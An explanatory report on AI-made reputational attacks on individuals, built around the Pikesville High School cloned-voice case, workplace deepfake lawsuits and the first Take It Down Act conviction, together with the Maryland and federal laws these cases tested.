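# AI-Made Reputational Attacks on Individuals: Cases, Laws and Platform Responses

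## What counts as a reputational attack made with AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, lets people with no technical training fabricate evidence about someone else. At the end of April 2026, an image appeared in Kosovo that seemed to show two politicians, Besnik Tahiri and Duda Balje, behaving improperly with each other in the country's parliament. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it as a purported AI manipulation among the cases added between May and July to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. The maker of such an image earns nothing directly from it, but it harms the people it shows when colleagues, voters or relatives see it and think less of them.

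A reputational attack is a deliberate attempt to change what others think of one identifiable person, the target. The attack is AI-made if the attacker uses AI to produce the material, such as a recording of words the target never spoke, an image of something that never happened, or an article about invented conduct. The intended audience is the people whose opinion the attacker wants to change, from a single employer to a whole electorate. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A generated article is not a deepfake because it doesn't reproduce anyone's face or voice, but it can serve the same purpose.

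The word "deliberate" leaves out falsehoods that chatbots produce by accident, as when a model invents a criminal record for a real person. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also counts only deliberate use of the tools and excludes harm from malfunctions with no discernible actor behind them. Ordinary users seem to make the same distinction. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) classified 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, and factual errors fell into a different branch from deliberate fakes. Posts about deepfakes were the largest group on the deliberate side, and most of them concerned nonconsensual intimate images.

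"One identifiable person" separates these attacks from influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift the opinions of a large public.

Reputational attacks work by lowering other people's opinion of the target, which separates them from impersonation fraud, even where both use the same cloned voice or face. One of Atherton's cases concerns a father in Somerset, England, who reportedly lost £140,000 after a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster, promoted a cryptocurrency scheme on Facebook. That scam depended on the public's trust in Lewis, whereas a reputational attacker tries to destroy trust in the target. Some harassment also falls outside the category. Marchal and colleagues describe clips in which the cloned voices of voice actors read out the actors' home addresses. The clips put the actors in danger but gave listeners no reason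 to think worse of them.

### Defamation, blackmail and their neighbours

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, lists four harms that fake content does to individuals. The two left-hand columns below paraphrase the report's table, and the other two apply the definition of a reputational attack.

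| Harm | What the attacker does | Whose reaction matters | Reputational attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Releases fake content that shows a person in compromising activity, such as sex or drug use, to damage their name or career or drive them out of public life | Employers, voters, family, the public | Yes |
| Psychological abuse and bullying | Makes harmful depictions of a person, often a child, mainly to traumatise them | The target | Only if the attacker also wants others to see them |
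| Scams and fraud | Uses fake content, such as a copied voice, to get a payment authorised | The person who controls the money | No |
| Blackmail and extortion | Makes fake content, such as intimate images, and threatens to release it unless the person pays | The target, who fears what others would think | Yes, in the form of a threat |

Defamation is the closest term, though it has a narrower technical meaning in court. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues use "sabotage" for damaging someone's reputation "for professional, personal, or political purposes", which covers most reputational attacks. Blackmail also counts because the attacker's leverage depends on how the target thinks an audience would react. The boundary with bullying is the least clear. Teenagers who share a fabricated nude of a classmate may want to hurt her, lower her standing, or both, and case records seldom show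 which.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that some fake content does harm even when everyone recognises it as synthetic. In the definition, "what others think" of a person includes more than what they believe happened. A coworker who opens a sexual forgery may know that it is false and still find it hard to see the target the same way.

An older scheme classifies these attacks differently. Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases of generative AI misuse that media reports described between January 2023 and March 2024. They sorted the cases by tactic (such as impersonation, falsified evidence and sexual imagery) and by goal. Attempts to defame politicians and dissidents went under opinion manipulation, which was the most common goal overall, at about 27% of cases. Similar attacks on public figures outside politics, including celebrities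 and high school principals, went under harassment, which made up about 6%. The scheme therefore classifies the same act differently depending on whether the target is a political figure. Many of the early sexual fakes of adults were not attacks on reputation in the strict sense, since eleven recorded uses were for profit, mostly celebrity pornography and paid "undressing" services, and eight were for harassment.

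### Voices, pictures and text

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a real person's voice from a sample recording. The software extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, and applies them to any sentence the user types. It needs only some recorded speech from the target. Politicians and broadcasters have hours of it online, and a teacher or manager may have left a voicemail greeting or a video of a school assembly. Half of the 56 uses of impersonation that Marchal and colleagues recorded relied on audio. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and fakes that combine video, sound and text appear easier to detect than sound alone. The best-known workplace case, the fake recording of the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, was audio only.

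Fabricated images and video start from a photograph. An image model can redraw part of an existing picture while leaving the rest as it was, or place a face from one picture in a new scene. A nudification tool automatically turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a false nude or sexual image. The face and often the background are real, and the model generates the body from patterns in its training images. One portrait from a social media profile or a school yearbook can be enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, the vast majority of these apps explicitly target women. Well-known products have also had such functions. In late December 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualise photographs of real women and minors, and TIME quoted an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour.

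Generated text comes from a language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones before. Attackers can use it without a recording of the target's voice or a photograph. They draw on the target's public record, such as a name, an employer, old posts or professional work, to tie a false accusation to a person readers can look up. Marchal and colleagues found that people who falsified content relied mostly on text and image generators, which they used to make fake books, news articles and website copy, and pictures to go with the articles. Style is little help to readers in recognizing generated text. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took its writing for a human's 77% of the time. The experiment tested conversations rather than articles, so it is only indirect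 evidence about written attacks, but the models have improved a good deal since.

### The course of an attack

Most attacks, whatever the material, pass through the same eight stages.

1. Motive. The attacker wants the target to lose something (a job, a relationship, an election, an argument) or wants payment for leaving them alone.
2. Source material. The attacker obtains the voice sample, photograph or public record. Often no theft is necessary, because the target or an employer has already published it.
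3. Fabrication. This used to demand skill or money. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the tools are now free or cheap and that people can use them anonymously.
4. First release. Someone sends or posts the fabrication for the first time, perhaps to three colleagues by email, perhaps to the world through an anonymous account. In extortion the attacker shows it to the target and threatens to go further.
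5. Spread. People who had no part in making the fabrication pass it on, many of them in good faith. From this point the attacker no longer controls it, and neither does anyone else.
6. Reaction of the intended audience. An employer suspends the target, a spouse demands an explanation, voters drift away. The worst damage usually happens here, and it can happen within hours.
7. Exposure. Someone establishes that the content is false and, in some cases, who made it. These are separate findings. Bengio and colleagues report that detection tools perform about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the test sets researchers use to grade them, and that tracing content to its maker is harder still when the maker used a model that anyone can download and run.
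8. Remedy. A platform removes the material, a prosecutor brings charges, a court awards damages, an employer reinstates the target. Continued influence, the lasting effect of a false claim on people who have since learned that it is false, can outlive all of these.

The order is not fixed. A quick debunking may reach the audience before it reacts, and an extortionist may never release anything if the target pays. Many attacks are never exposed as fakes, and these are the least documented because outsiders see them as ordinary disgrace. Exposing fakes can also help the guilty, because once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Marchal and colleagues were already seeing prominent people do this in 2024.

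### How incidents enter the count

Commonly quoted figures for AI harms come largely from databases of news stories. One of the biggest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry gathers over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated events. Further automated steps write a summary and merge similar entries. The OECD's four headings for harm are health, critical infrastructure, rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. None of them names reputation,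 so a smear has to qualify as a violation of someone's rights.

In September 2026 the OECD put the total at about 17,600 incidents and hazards of every kind, which it says are probably only a subset of what happens. The monitor misses attacks on individuals that stay inside one office or family, because they never reach a newspaper. It may count attacks that do reach the papers more than once, because it collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to register as a separate event. The release of a fake recording, the arrest of its maker and the sentencing can be months apart, so they count as one event only if the automated merging step links them.

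Some entries are not events. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is based on a general article about the growth of deepfakes. The OECD's *AI Deepfake and Generative Content Cause Widespread Harm to Consumers* (2026) combines fake reviews, business losses, reputational damage and the abuse of women in a single entry.

A rise in such counts is therefore hard to interpret. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI have grown eightfold since 2022. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that raw totals depend on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A change in any one of these could produce an eightfold rise. The OECD hints at this on its front page, where it notes that incidents have drawn more media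 attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Separating the three requires a measure of how much the technology is used, which barely exists for deepfakes. For self-driving cars, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could divide incidents by the autonomous miles in California's official records. For deepfakes, they used the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. This substitute is ingenious but weak, because a bookmark doesn't show that someone used the tool, and the sample excludes commercial nudification apps.

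Abraham and colleagues also trace how a claim can gain authority as it moves through the press. A blog post on the AI Incident Database's site called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Editorial choices also affect coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that the AI risks in the news differed across six countries. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most space to malicious misuse and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental effects.

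The AI Incident Database relies more on human editors. Its cluster of Kosovo cases, which includes the image of Tahiri and Balje, exists partly because Atherton worked backwards through local coverage that outlets abroad had ignored. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of frequency. His headings also don't separate reputational attacks from other incidents. The Kosovo image is among 25 political and civic cases, while the group with "reputation" in its title also includes a fake picture that misled officials searching for an escaped wolf.

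Surveys don't depend on press coverage. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Atherton's three-month batch of database entries, drawn from the whole world, has twelve for synthetic sexual abuse. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about any time in the past and one database entry can cover many victims. The survey also misses people who don't know that such images of them exist. The report gives no comparable survey figure for cloned voices or invented articles, and it finds little expert consensus on how common sabotage is.

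## Workplace sabotage: the cloned voice of a Maryland school principal

Eric Eiswert, then principal of Pikesville High School, had worked in the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, for 27 years when a recording of what seemed to be his voice spread across social media on 17 January 2024. Law&Crime's *Refused to correct the record* describes the clip, in which a man complains that "ungrateful" Black students couldn't "test their way out of a paper bag" and says that one more complaint from a Jew will make him "join the other side".

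Eiswert had said none of this. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made the clip with a commercial voice-cloning service. According to Newsday, officials considered the case one of the first in which someone used AI to embarrass another person for personal gain.

### A dispute over money and a contract

In December 2023, Eiswert opened an inquiry into Darien's handling of school money, according to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024), which draws on the police charging documents. The inquiry concerned $1,916 in school funds that went to an assistant girls' soccer coach who, police said, never did the job. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that police also said the supposed coach was Darien's roommate.

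The other reported motive is Darien's contract. *Life will never be the same* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) summarises the statement of facts that prosecutors read in court. According to the statement, Eiswert had talked to Darien about not renewing the contract because of poor performance, failure to follow procedures and unwillingness to respect the chain of command. He had also reprimanded Darien for firing a coach without Eiswert's approval.

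Darien may have had both motives. If he was punishing Eiswert for the money inquiry, he was arguably retaliating against a witness to a suspected theft, which is a crime in itself, whereas taking revenge for a lost contract is not. Police originally charged Darien with theft and retaliation against a witness.

Darien opened an account on a voice-cloning website, paid for a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. Eiswert later alleged that Darien had secretly recorded him. Someone edited the resulting clip and added background noise to make it sound more realistic. Darien also uploaded audio files to his Gmail account, one of them named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3".

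He then sent the recording to two teachers at the school with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". It was on social media about 30 minutes later, though Eiswert's lawsuit dates the email to 16 January, a day before the clip spread. Eiswert alleged that the teachers passed it directly to students without checking whether it was authentic. An Instagram account about crime in Baltimore, with 261,000 followers, also posted it. Politicians and civil rights activists shared the clip and called for Eiswert's removal.

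### How investigators exposed the fake

Detectives interviewed Eiswert on the day the clip appeared. He denied making the remarks and said he believed someone had used AI and thought Darien was responsible. All of this was correct, but he had no way to prove it.

According to Eiswert's lawsuit, as The Banner reported, his union's representatives had forensic experts examine the audio and gave the school system the result within 48 hours. The experts judged the clip "at a minimum, substantially altered" and possibly fabricated entirely with AI. Eiswert also passed a polygraph test. Assistant principal Kathryn Albert, whom listeners took to be the "Kathy" addressed in the clip, told detectives that she had not been present for any such remarks.

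Police sought their own opinions from Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, from a second analyst and from the FBI. The experts concluded that the recording was suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. In court, prosecutors relied on Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver. He found traces of AI-generated content in the audio and identified the added background noise.

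None of this showed who had made the clip. Police tied Darien to the Gmail account that had sent it to the teachers. They also had evidence that he had used the school system's network to reach OpenAI's tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat. That was weak evidence on its own, because people use such tools for many ordinary purposes. On 25 April 2024 police announced that the recording was AI-generated and arrested Darien at Baltimore/Washington airport. Security staff had stopped him over a gun in his luggage, and a check of his name turned up the warrant.

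The most direct evidence came from Darien's phone, which detectives had a warrant for but needed nine months to get into. Even if they had seized it on the day the clip appeared, they would not have got into it until October 2024, which means they arrested him before seeing its contents. They eventually found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning" and had used a website to make the recording. Analysts could say within days that the clip was probably false, but the full case against its maker took most of a year.

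### Fourteen weeks of disbelief

The school system immediately removed Eiswert from Pikesville High. He alleged that it also cut him off from his school email and his colleagues. Callers flooded the front desk, and people posted hateful messages online. One person wrote that the world would be better if he were dead. Police patrolled his home. Staff at the school said they felt unsafe, and some teachers feared that Darien had hidden recording devices elsewhere in the building.

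Fourteen weeks passed between the release of the clip and the police announcement. Eiswert had given the true account on the first day, and his union had publicly called the clip an AI fake, but The Banner reports that many people believed for months that it was genuine. Their doubts about the denials are understandable. Listeners recognised the voice, a principal who really had said those things would also have blamed AI, and a union has a duty to defend its members.

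The school system was better placed to change the minds of people who believed the recording. Eiswert alleged that it did no investigation of its own, and that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, condemned the language in the recording in a way that implied it was real. No court has tested these claims, and the school system has declined to discuss them.

Eiswert did not return to his post after the police announcement. District staff ran the school until the end of the school year, and in June 2024 he became principal of Sparrows Point Middle School, a move he says he had no choice in. At the sentencing in April 2025, Judge Jan Marshall Alexander said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, an example of how a false claim can keep influencing people. Eiswert said he was slowly rebuilding his career.

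### The plea, and the missing crime of forgery

Darien's trial was due to begin on 28 January 2025, but the FBI arrested him a day earlier on unrelated charges. On 28 April he entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, a misdemeanor. A defendant who enters an Alford plea does not admit the crime but accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him, and the court sentences him as it would after a guilty plea. The deal eliminated the charges of theft, stalking and retaliation against a witness. Alexander sentenced Darien to four months in the county jail.

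Darien told the judge that he took responsibility "for my part". John Cox, the deputy state's attorney, said outside the court that Darien was still not accepting full responsibility. Segelbaum (2026) reported in *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* that Darien has since gone to federal prison for child exploitation.

None of the original charges was for making a false recording of another person, because Maryland had no such crime in 2024. The nearest crime was identity fraud. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 8* (2026) prints the older statute alongside the changes to it. The older statute made it a crime to assume another person's identity in order to avoid arrest or prosecution, or to do so with fraudulent intent in order to obtain something of value, get health care or escape a debt.

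Darien wanted to disgrace his principal, a purpose that was not on the list. A prosecutor could perhaps have argued that he hoped to save his job and that a job is a thing of value, but a defence lawyer could easily have countered this. Cox later told state senators that investigators had struggled to fit the conduct into existing criminal law, according to Citizen Portal's *Judicial Committee hears bill to criminalize AI deepfake identity fraud*.

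The charge of disturbing school operations was much easier to prove, because the phone calls, extra police and frightened staff were plain evidence of disruption. Prosecutors did not have to establish what a cloned voice is in law or how much Eiswert's name was worth. However, the offence carries at most six months in jail. Before the plea, Darien's lawyer, Jasmine Hope, argued that even this charge did not fit and that the state was trying to "criminalize conduct that is not criminal".

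Maryland's legislators took two attempts to fill the gap. A 2025 bill against AI impersonation failed, although the county's chief prosecutor supported it. The Banner reported that its sponsor, Senator Hester, attributed the failure to the amount of legislation the General Assembly must consider in a 90-day session. The 2026 version passed the Senate 45–0 and the House of Delegates 132–0. It took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the bill's official history, the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026).

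The new law makes it a felony to use AI or a deepfake, with fraudulent intent, to harm someone by impersonating or falsely depicting that person or anyone else. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for one victim and ten years for two or more. Victims can also sue and ask a court to order the attacker to stop.

The wording leaves some room for argument:

- "Harm" means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage. Loss of reputation is not on the list, so prosecutors must show that the attack caused distress or cost the target money. Eiswert could probably have met that test.
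- The definition of a deepfake includes audio recordings, but it also requires that an ordinary person would take "an image" for the real individual. A cloned voice has no image. Prosecutors can avoid the problem by charging the use of "artificial intelligence", which the law lists separately.
- Fraudulent intent is still a requirement, and a defendant may say that he meant to humiliate someone without defrauding anyone.

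Legislators could not apply the law to a recording from 2024, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### The suits against the school system

Eiswert sued Darien, the school system, the superintendent, other officials and the two teachers on 7 January 2025, before Darien's plea. His central claims against the school system concerned the periods before and after the recording.

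He argued that the school system should never have hired Darien. The Banner had found at least 29 false claims on four of Darien's job applications, including degrees he never earned. Darien had applied to Baltimore County with two résumés under different names, and Florida had refused him a teaching certificate in 2016. Rogers blamed loopholes in the hiring process and said staff had followed the rules.

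Eiswert also argued that the school system "refused to correct the record" once it had the union's expert analysis. His claims included defamation, negligent hiring and supervision, and violations of federal civil rights law.

In autumn 2025, federal judge Richard D. Bennett wrote that he understood the case had "resolved". The parties did not disclose the settlement terms, and The Banner filed a public records request for them. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether an employer must publicly correct a false recording of its own employee.

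Albert raised the question again on 1 June 2026, when she sued Darien, the school system and several current and former staff members in the county's circuit court. Darien never imitated her voice, and the speaker in the clip says only "Kathy". Albert says that the first name was enough for the public to identify her, that people called her a racist and demanded her resignation, and that the top search results for her name still concern the clip.

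She moved to a job supervising online learning to "get out of the public eye", installed security cameras at home and began seeing a therapist. She is seeking damages and a public apology for defamation, negligent hiring and invasion of privacy. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026. Under the 2026 law, a prosecutor in a similar case could argue that someone in Albert's position is a second victim. If the court agreed, the maximum prison term would double.

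### A trooper in Washington State and a meteorologist in Nashville

Darien's clip turned the public against a man, and his employer then removed him. In two other American cases, employees say that AI fakes added to harassment they already faced at work, and that their employers had failed to deal with it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) treats both as early examples of a kind of dispute that isn't yet widespread but which employment lawyers expect to become more common. Neither case has produced a published ruling, so the accounts below come mostly from the employees' complaints.

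Collin Overend Pearson, who is gay, has been a Washington State Patrol trooper for about 19 years. He says agency personnel made an AI video in December 2025 that shows him and another uniformed trooper kissing while a voice says, "this is SWAT training, no homo". The video circulated among troopers. According to *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*, Pearson's lawyer, Mark Conrad, said the video is especially damaging because it looks real.

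Pearson sued on 19 December in a state court, and most of his complaint concerns earlier events. KIRO 7 sets them out:

- In 2023 a police department withdrew a job offer after a State Patrol captain advised its chief not to hire him.
- In December 2023 a trooper entered his home without consent after he overslept and missed a shift. The investigation that followed effectively revealed his sexuality to others at the agency, which later acknowledged that the entry was illegal.
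- In 2024 someone using a false name accused him of threatening behaviour at a gay bar. Investigators found no sustained misconduct.

Accounts differ on who made the video. Kelley and Asghar write in *Deepfakes in the Workplace* that Pearson accuses a supervisor of making it. News reports of the complaint mention only "personnel". Conrad told FOX 13 Seattle (*Trooper sues Washington State Patrol over AI deepfake video, harassment*) that he hoped discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, would reveal who made it. The State Patrol has declined to comment.

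Bree Smith (full name Bree Smith Friedrichs) presented the weather on Nashville's NewsChannel 5 from 2016 until January 2025. In December 2025 she filed a federal suit against the station's owner, Scripps Media. According to HCAMag's *Nashville meteorologist claims Scripps ran sham probe, brushed off deepfakes*, she alleges that managers tolerated a male colleague's sexist remarks for years, promised her a neutral outside investigator in 2022 who turned out to work for Scripps, and then took away her duties in retaliation.

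In October 2024 she received emails containing sexually suggestive AI images that used her face, and asked management to involve the company's lawyers. A manager allegedly replied that "the laws have not caught up with the technology" and told her not to let it get in her head.

The people behind Smith's images seem to have had no connection to the station. CBS News' *Former TV meteorologist fights deepfakes after her image was doctored* reports that scammers used the pictures to try to extort money from other people, exploiting a broadcaster's familiarity as the scam that used Martin Lewis's face did. Any damage to Smith's standing was a side effect, so her case is a reputational attack only in a loose sense. It is included here because of how she says her employer responded when she reported the images.

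NewsChannel 5 says it thoroughly investigated all her concerns and took appropriate action, that the suit has no merit, and that it had been negotiating to keep her. Smith now works for a rival station, which promoted her to chief meteorologist in November 2026. FTVLive's *Life After Scripps* (2026) covered the promotion and mentions the suit but no decision in it.

### When discrimination law makes an employer liable

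The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has read "sex" to include sexual orientation and gender identity. Harassment counts as discrimination when it happens because of one of these traits and is severe or pervasive enough to make the workplace hostile. Courts apply the same test to a deepfake as to a spoken insult. Schwanda Rountree, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a derogatory image can support a claim if coworkers circulate or discuss it and it affects the victim's ability to work.

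An employer can be liable without having made the fake, and the test depends on who did.

| Who harasses the employee | When the employer is liable under Title VII |
|---|---|
| A supervisor | Always, if the harassment ends in a dismissal, demotion or similar decision. Otherwise, unless the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure |
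| A coworker | If the employer knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it |
| An outsider, such as a customer or an anonymous scammer | Courts disagree. Many apply the coworker test and consider how much control the employer had. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held in 2025, in *Bivens v. Zep*, that the employer must have intended the harassment |

Who made the video therefore matters in Pearson's case. He is suing under Washington's discrimination law and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but state harassment law broadly resembles the federal rules. If a supervisor made the video, as Kelley and Asghar say, the agency's position is much weaker.

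If a coworker made the video, Pearson has to show that the agency had notice and did too little. He sued at most 19 days after the video appeared, which left the agency little time to respond. His argument probably depends on the earlier incidents and the legal claim he had already filed with the state. Conrad says Pearson meant that claim as a warning to stop the behaviour, but "the conduct escalated" instead.

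Smith's difficulty is in the last row of the table. Her suit is in Tennessee, outsiders apparently made the images, and the published accounts don't suggest that her colleagues shared them. A claim based on the images alone would have to meet a very high standard. Her case is stronger on the male colleague and the alleged retaliation, and the managers' response to the deepfakes is further evidence of how they treated her complaints.

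Kelley and Asghar cite one case that an employee won, in which a California appeal court upheld a $4 million verdict for a police captain after an explicit picture resembling her circulated at work. They call the picture AI-generated, which is doubtful because it dates from 2018, before easy-to-use image generators existed. The case is still relevant because the harm came from colleagues believing the picture showed her.

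In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, published guidance that listed sharing AI-generated and deepfake sexual images as an example of harassment. In January 2026 it voted two to one to withdraw the whole document, after a court had struck down the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that her colleagues could have removed only the sections they disagreed with (Michigan Public, 2026). Boyle (2026) points out in *Federal* that the withdrawal did not change the harassment laws. Employers therefore have the same legal duties as before.

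Lawyers who advise employers recommend similar precautions. Robert Szyba, also interviewed by Bloomberg Government, recommends policies that specifically address AI misuse, including some off-duty conduct, because general rules give staff too little guidance. Kelley and Asghar add that investigators should examine digital files as rigorously as physical evidence and treat both the accused and the complainant fairly.

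By Eiswert's account, he was not treated fairly when he was accused. Title VII would have helped him little, because nothing in the record suggests that Darien attacked him because of his race, sex or religion. That is presumably why he relied on negligence, defamation and civil rights claims.

Anti-discrimination duties to students and staff may have worked against Eiswert. A school system that hears its principal apparently abusing Black students and Jews has legal and moral reasons to act at once, and Darien's forgery exploited that pressure. The school system could have put Eiswert on leave and also told the public that experts disputed the recording. If his complaint is accurate, the school system had the experts' findings within two days and kept them from the public.

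## Harassment: sexual forgeries sent to victims' families and coworkers in Ohio

Between December 2024 and June 2025, James Strahler II of Columbus, Ohio, sent harassing messages to at least six women. He also sent sexual images, some real and some AI-made, to victims' mothers and to one woman's boss and coworkers. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. In September 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, but the new law can account for very little of that time.

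### A campaign through other people

Peter Beck describes how the campaign began in the newsletter Court Watch, drawing on the complaint and the indictment. After a woman ended a relationship with Strahler, she started receiving texts from numbers she didn't know, followed by violent voicemails and nude pictures of herself. She recognised some of the pictures as ones she had taken. Others, which she had never seen, showed her changing clothes or using the bathroom. She then received videos that appeared to show her having sex with various men, including her father. She could tell the videos were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body wasn't hers. Her mother was also receiving texts and images.

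After almost two weeks she went to the police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus. She also confided in friends, including Strahler, who offered to leave his phone on so she could always reach him. "My heart hurts seeing this happen to you," he texted. When police questioned him two days after her report, he admitted sending the messages, pictures and voicemails, one of which contained a rape threat.

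Kristen Winter, a detective on the case, told A&E Crime + Investigation (*An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*, 2026) that Ohio had no sextortion law at the time, so the local charge was "dissemination of illicit images", a misdemeanor. Strahler soon left jail under an order that barred him from contacting the woman. Such an order offers little protection against a reputational attack, because the attacker can write to people the target knows without contacting the target.

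In April 2025 the woman learned that coworkers had received images of her from an unknown sender. According to the police affidavit, as reported in Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026), some were real nude photographs of her and others were pornographic pictures with her face added. Strahler had admitted in January to sending at least one of them. The woman also started to get calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers.

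The mixture of real and fabricated images probably made the attack more harmful, because a coworker who recognised one picture as genuine had some reason to believe the rest. Eiswert could truthfully say that every word on the Pikesville recording was false, but the woman in Ohio couldn't say the same of every picture.

Police obtained a warrant, seized Strahler's phone and found that he was targeting two more women he had dated. He had looked up their mothers' contact details and photographs online and used AI to make images of the women in incestuous scenes. He then demanded real nude photographs and threatened to send the fakes to friends, family and coworkers if he didn't get them, a practice known as sextortion. In June two more victims called the police, who brought in the FBI. Officers arrested Strahler again on 12 June, and federal prosecutors filed charges on 23 June.

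According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* (2026), Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Beck notes that this far exceeds the number of leading commercial models and infers that Strahler sought out models built for sexual content. Strahler had posted more than 700 images to a website that Dutch authorities have since taken offline, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone. He also made and posted AI-generated sexual images of minors.

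Kolina Koltai, who researches AI abuse for the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026) that offenders of this kind often produce as much material as Strahler did. His case stands out for how carefully he chose his recipients.

### What the new federal crime covers

The Take It Down Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare for a separate requirement to remove reported images within 48 hours.

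The Act defines a digital forgery as an image or video of an identifiable person, showing nudity or sexual conduct, that someone has made or altered with technology, including AI. A reasonable person viewing it as a whole must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one. A person is identifiable if their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears with the image.

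When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published the forgery through an "interactive computer service", a term that takes in websites, apps and most other online services;
- the person did not consent to the publication;
- the image does not depict something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and is not a matter of public concern;
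- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison. When the person shown is a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone.

The federal list of harms includes reputational harm, unlike Maryland's 2026 law. The federal crime is otherwise much narrower. It would not cover the Pikesville recording, because a cloned voice is not a visual depiction. It almost certainly would not cover the video that shows Pearson kissing another trooper in uniform either.

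Two parts of the definition could make cases like Strahler's harder to prosecute. The Act doesn't define "publish." In defamation law, telling one other person is enough, but a defendant could argue that a text message to three coworkers isn't publication, or that it didn't pass through an interactive computer service. Strahler had also posted forgeries of his first victim and her mother on a public website, which was easier to prosecute.

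The other difficulty is the requirement that a forgery look authentic. Strahler's first victim saw that the videos of her were fake, and a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable stranger would also have seen this. A defendant could argue that the fakes were too crude to look authentic, even though crude fakes can still humiliate the person they show.

Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill because he thought its language was vague and its criminal penalties might be too broad. Several civil liberties groups shared his doubts, but he dropped his opposition under public pressure. Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, so no jury or appeals court had reason to rule in his case on how far the wording extends or whether it respects the First Amendment.

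### How much of the sentence rests on the forgeries

The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws, which kept Maryland from applying its new felony to Darien, also limited the case against Strahler. He began the harassment in December 2024, but the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, 24 days before his arrest in June. The forgery charge can cover only what he published in those 24 days, so it excludes the images that reached coworkers in April.

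According to Beck, Strahler pleaded guilty to all four counts in the indictment. WHIO, a television station in Dayton, and 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) both reported the sentence of 8 September 2026 as a single total for all the counts.

| Count | Longest possible prison term |
|---|---|
| Publishing digital forgeries of an adult | 2 years |
| Cyberstalking, two counts | 5 years each |
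| Producing obscene images of minors | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |

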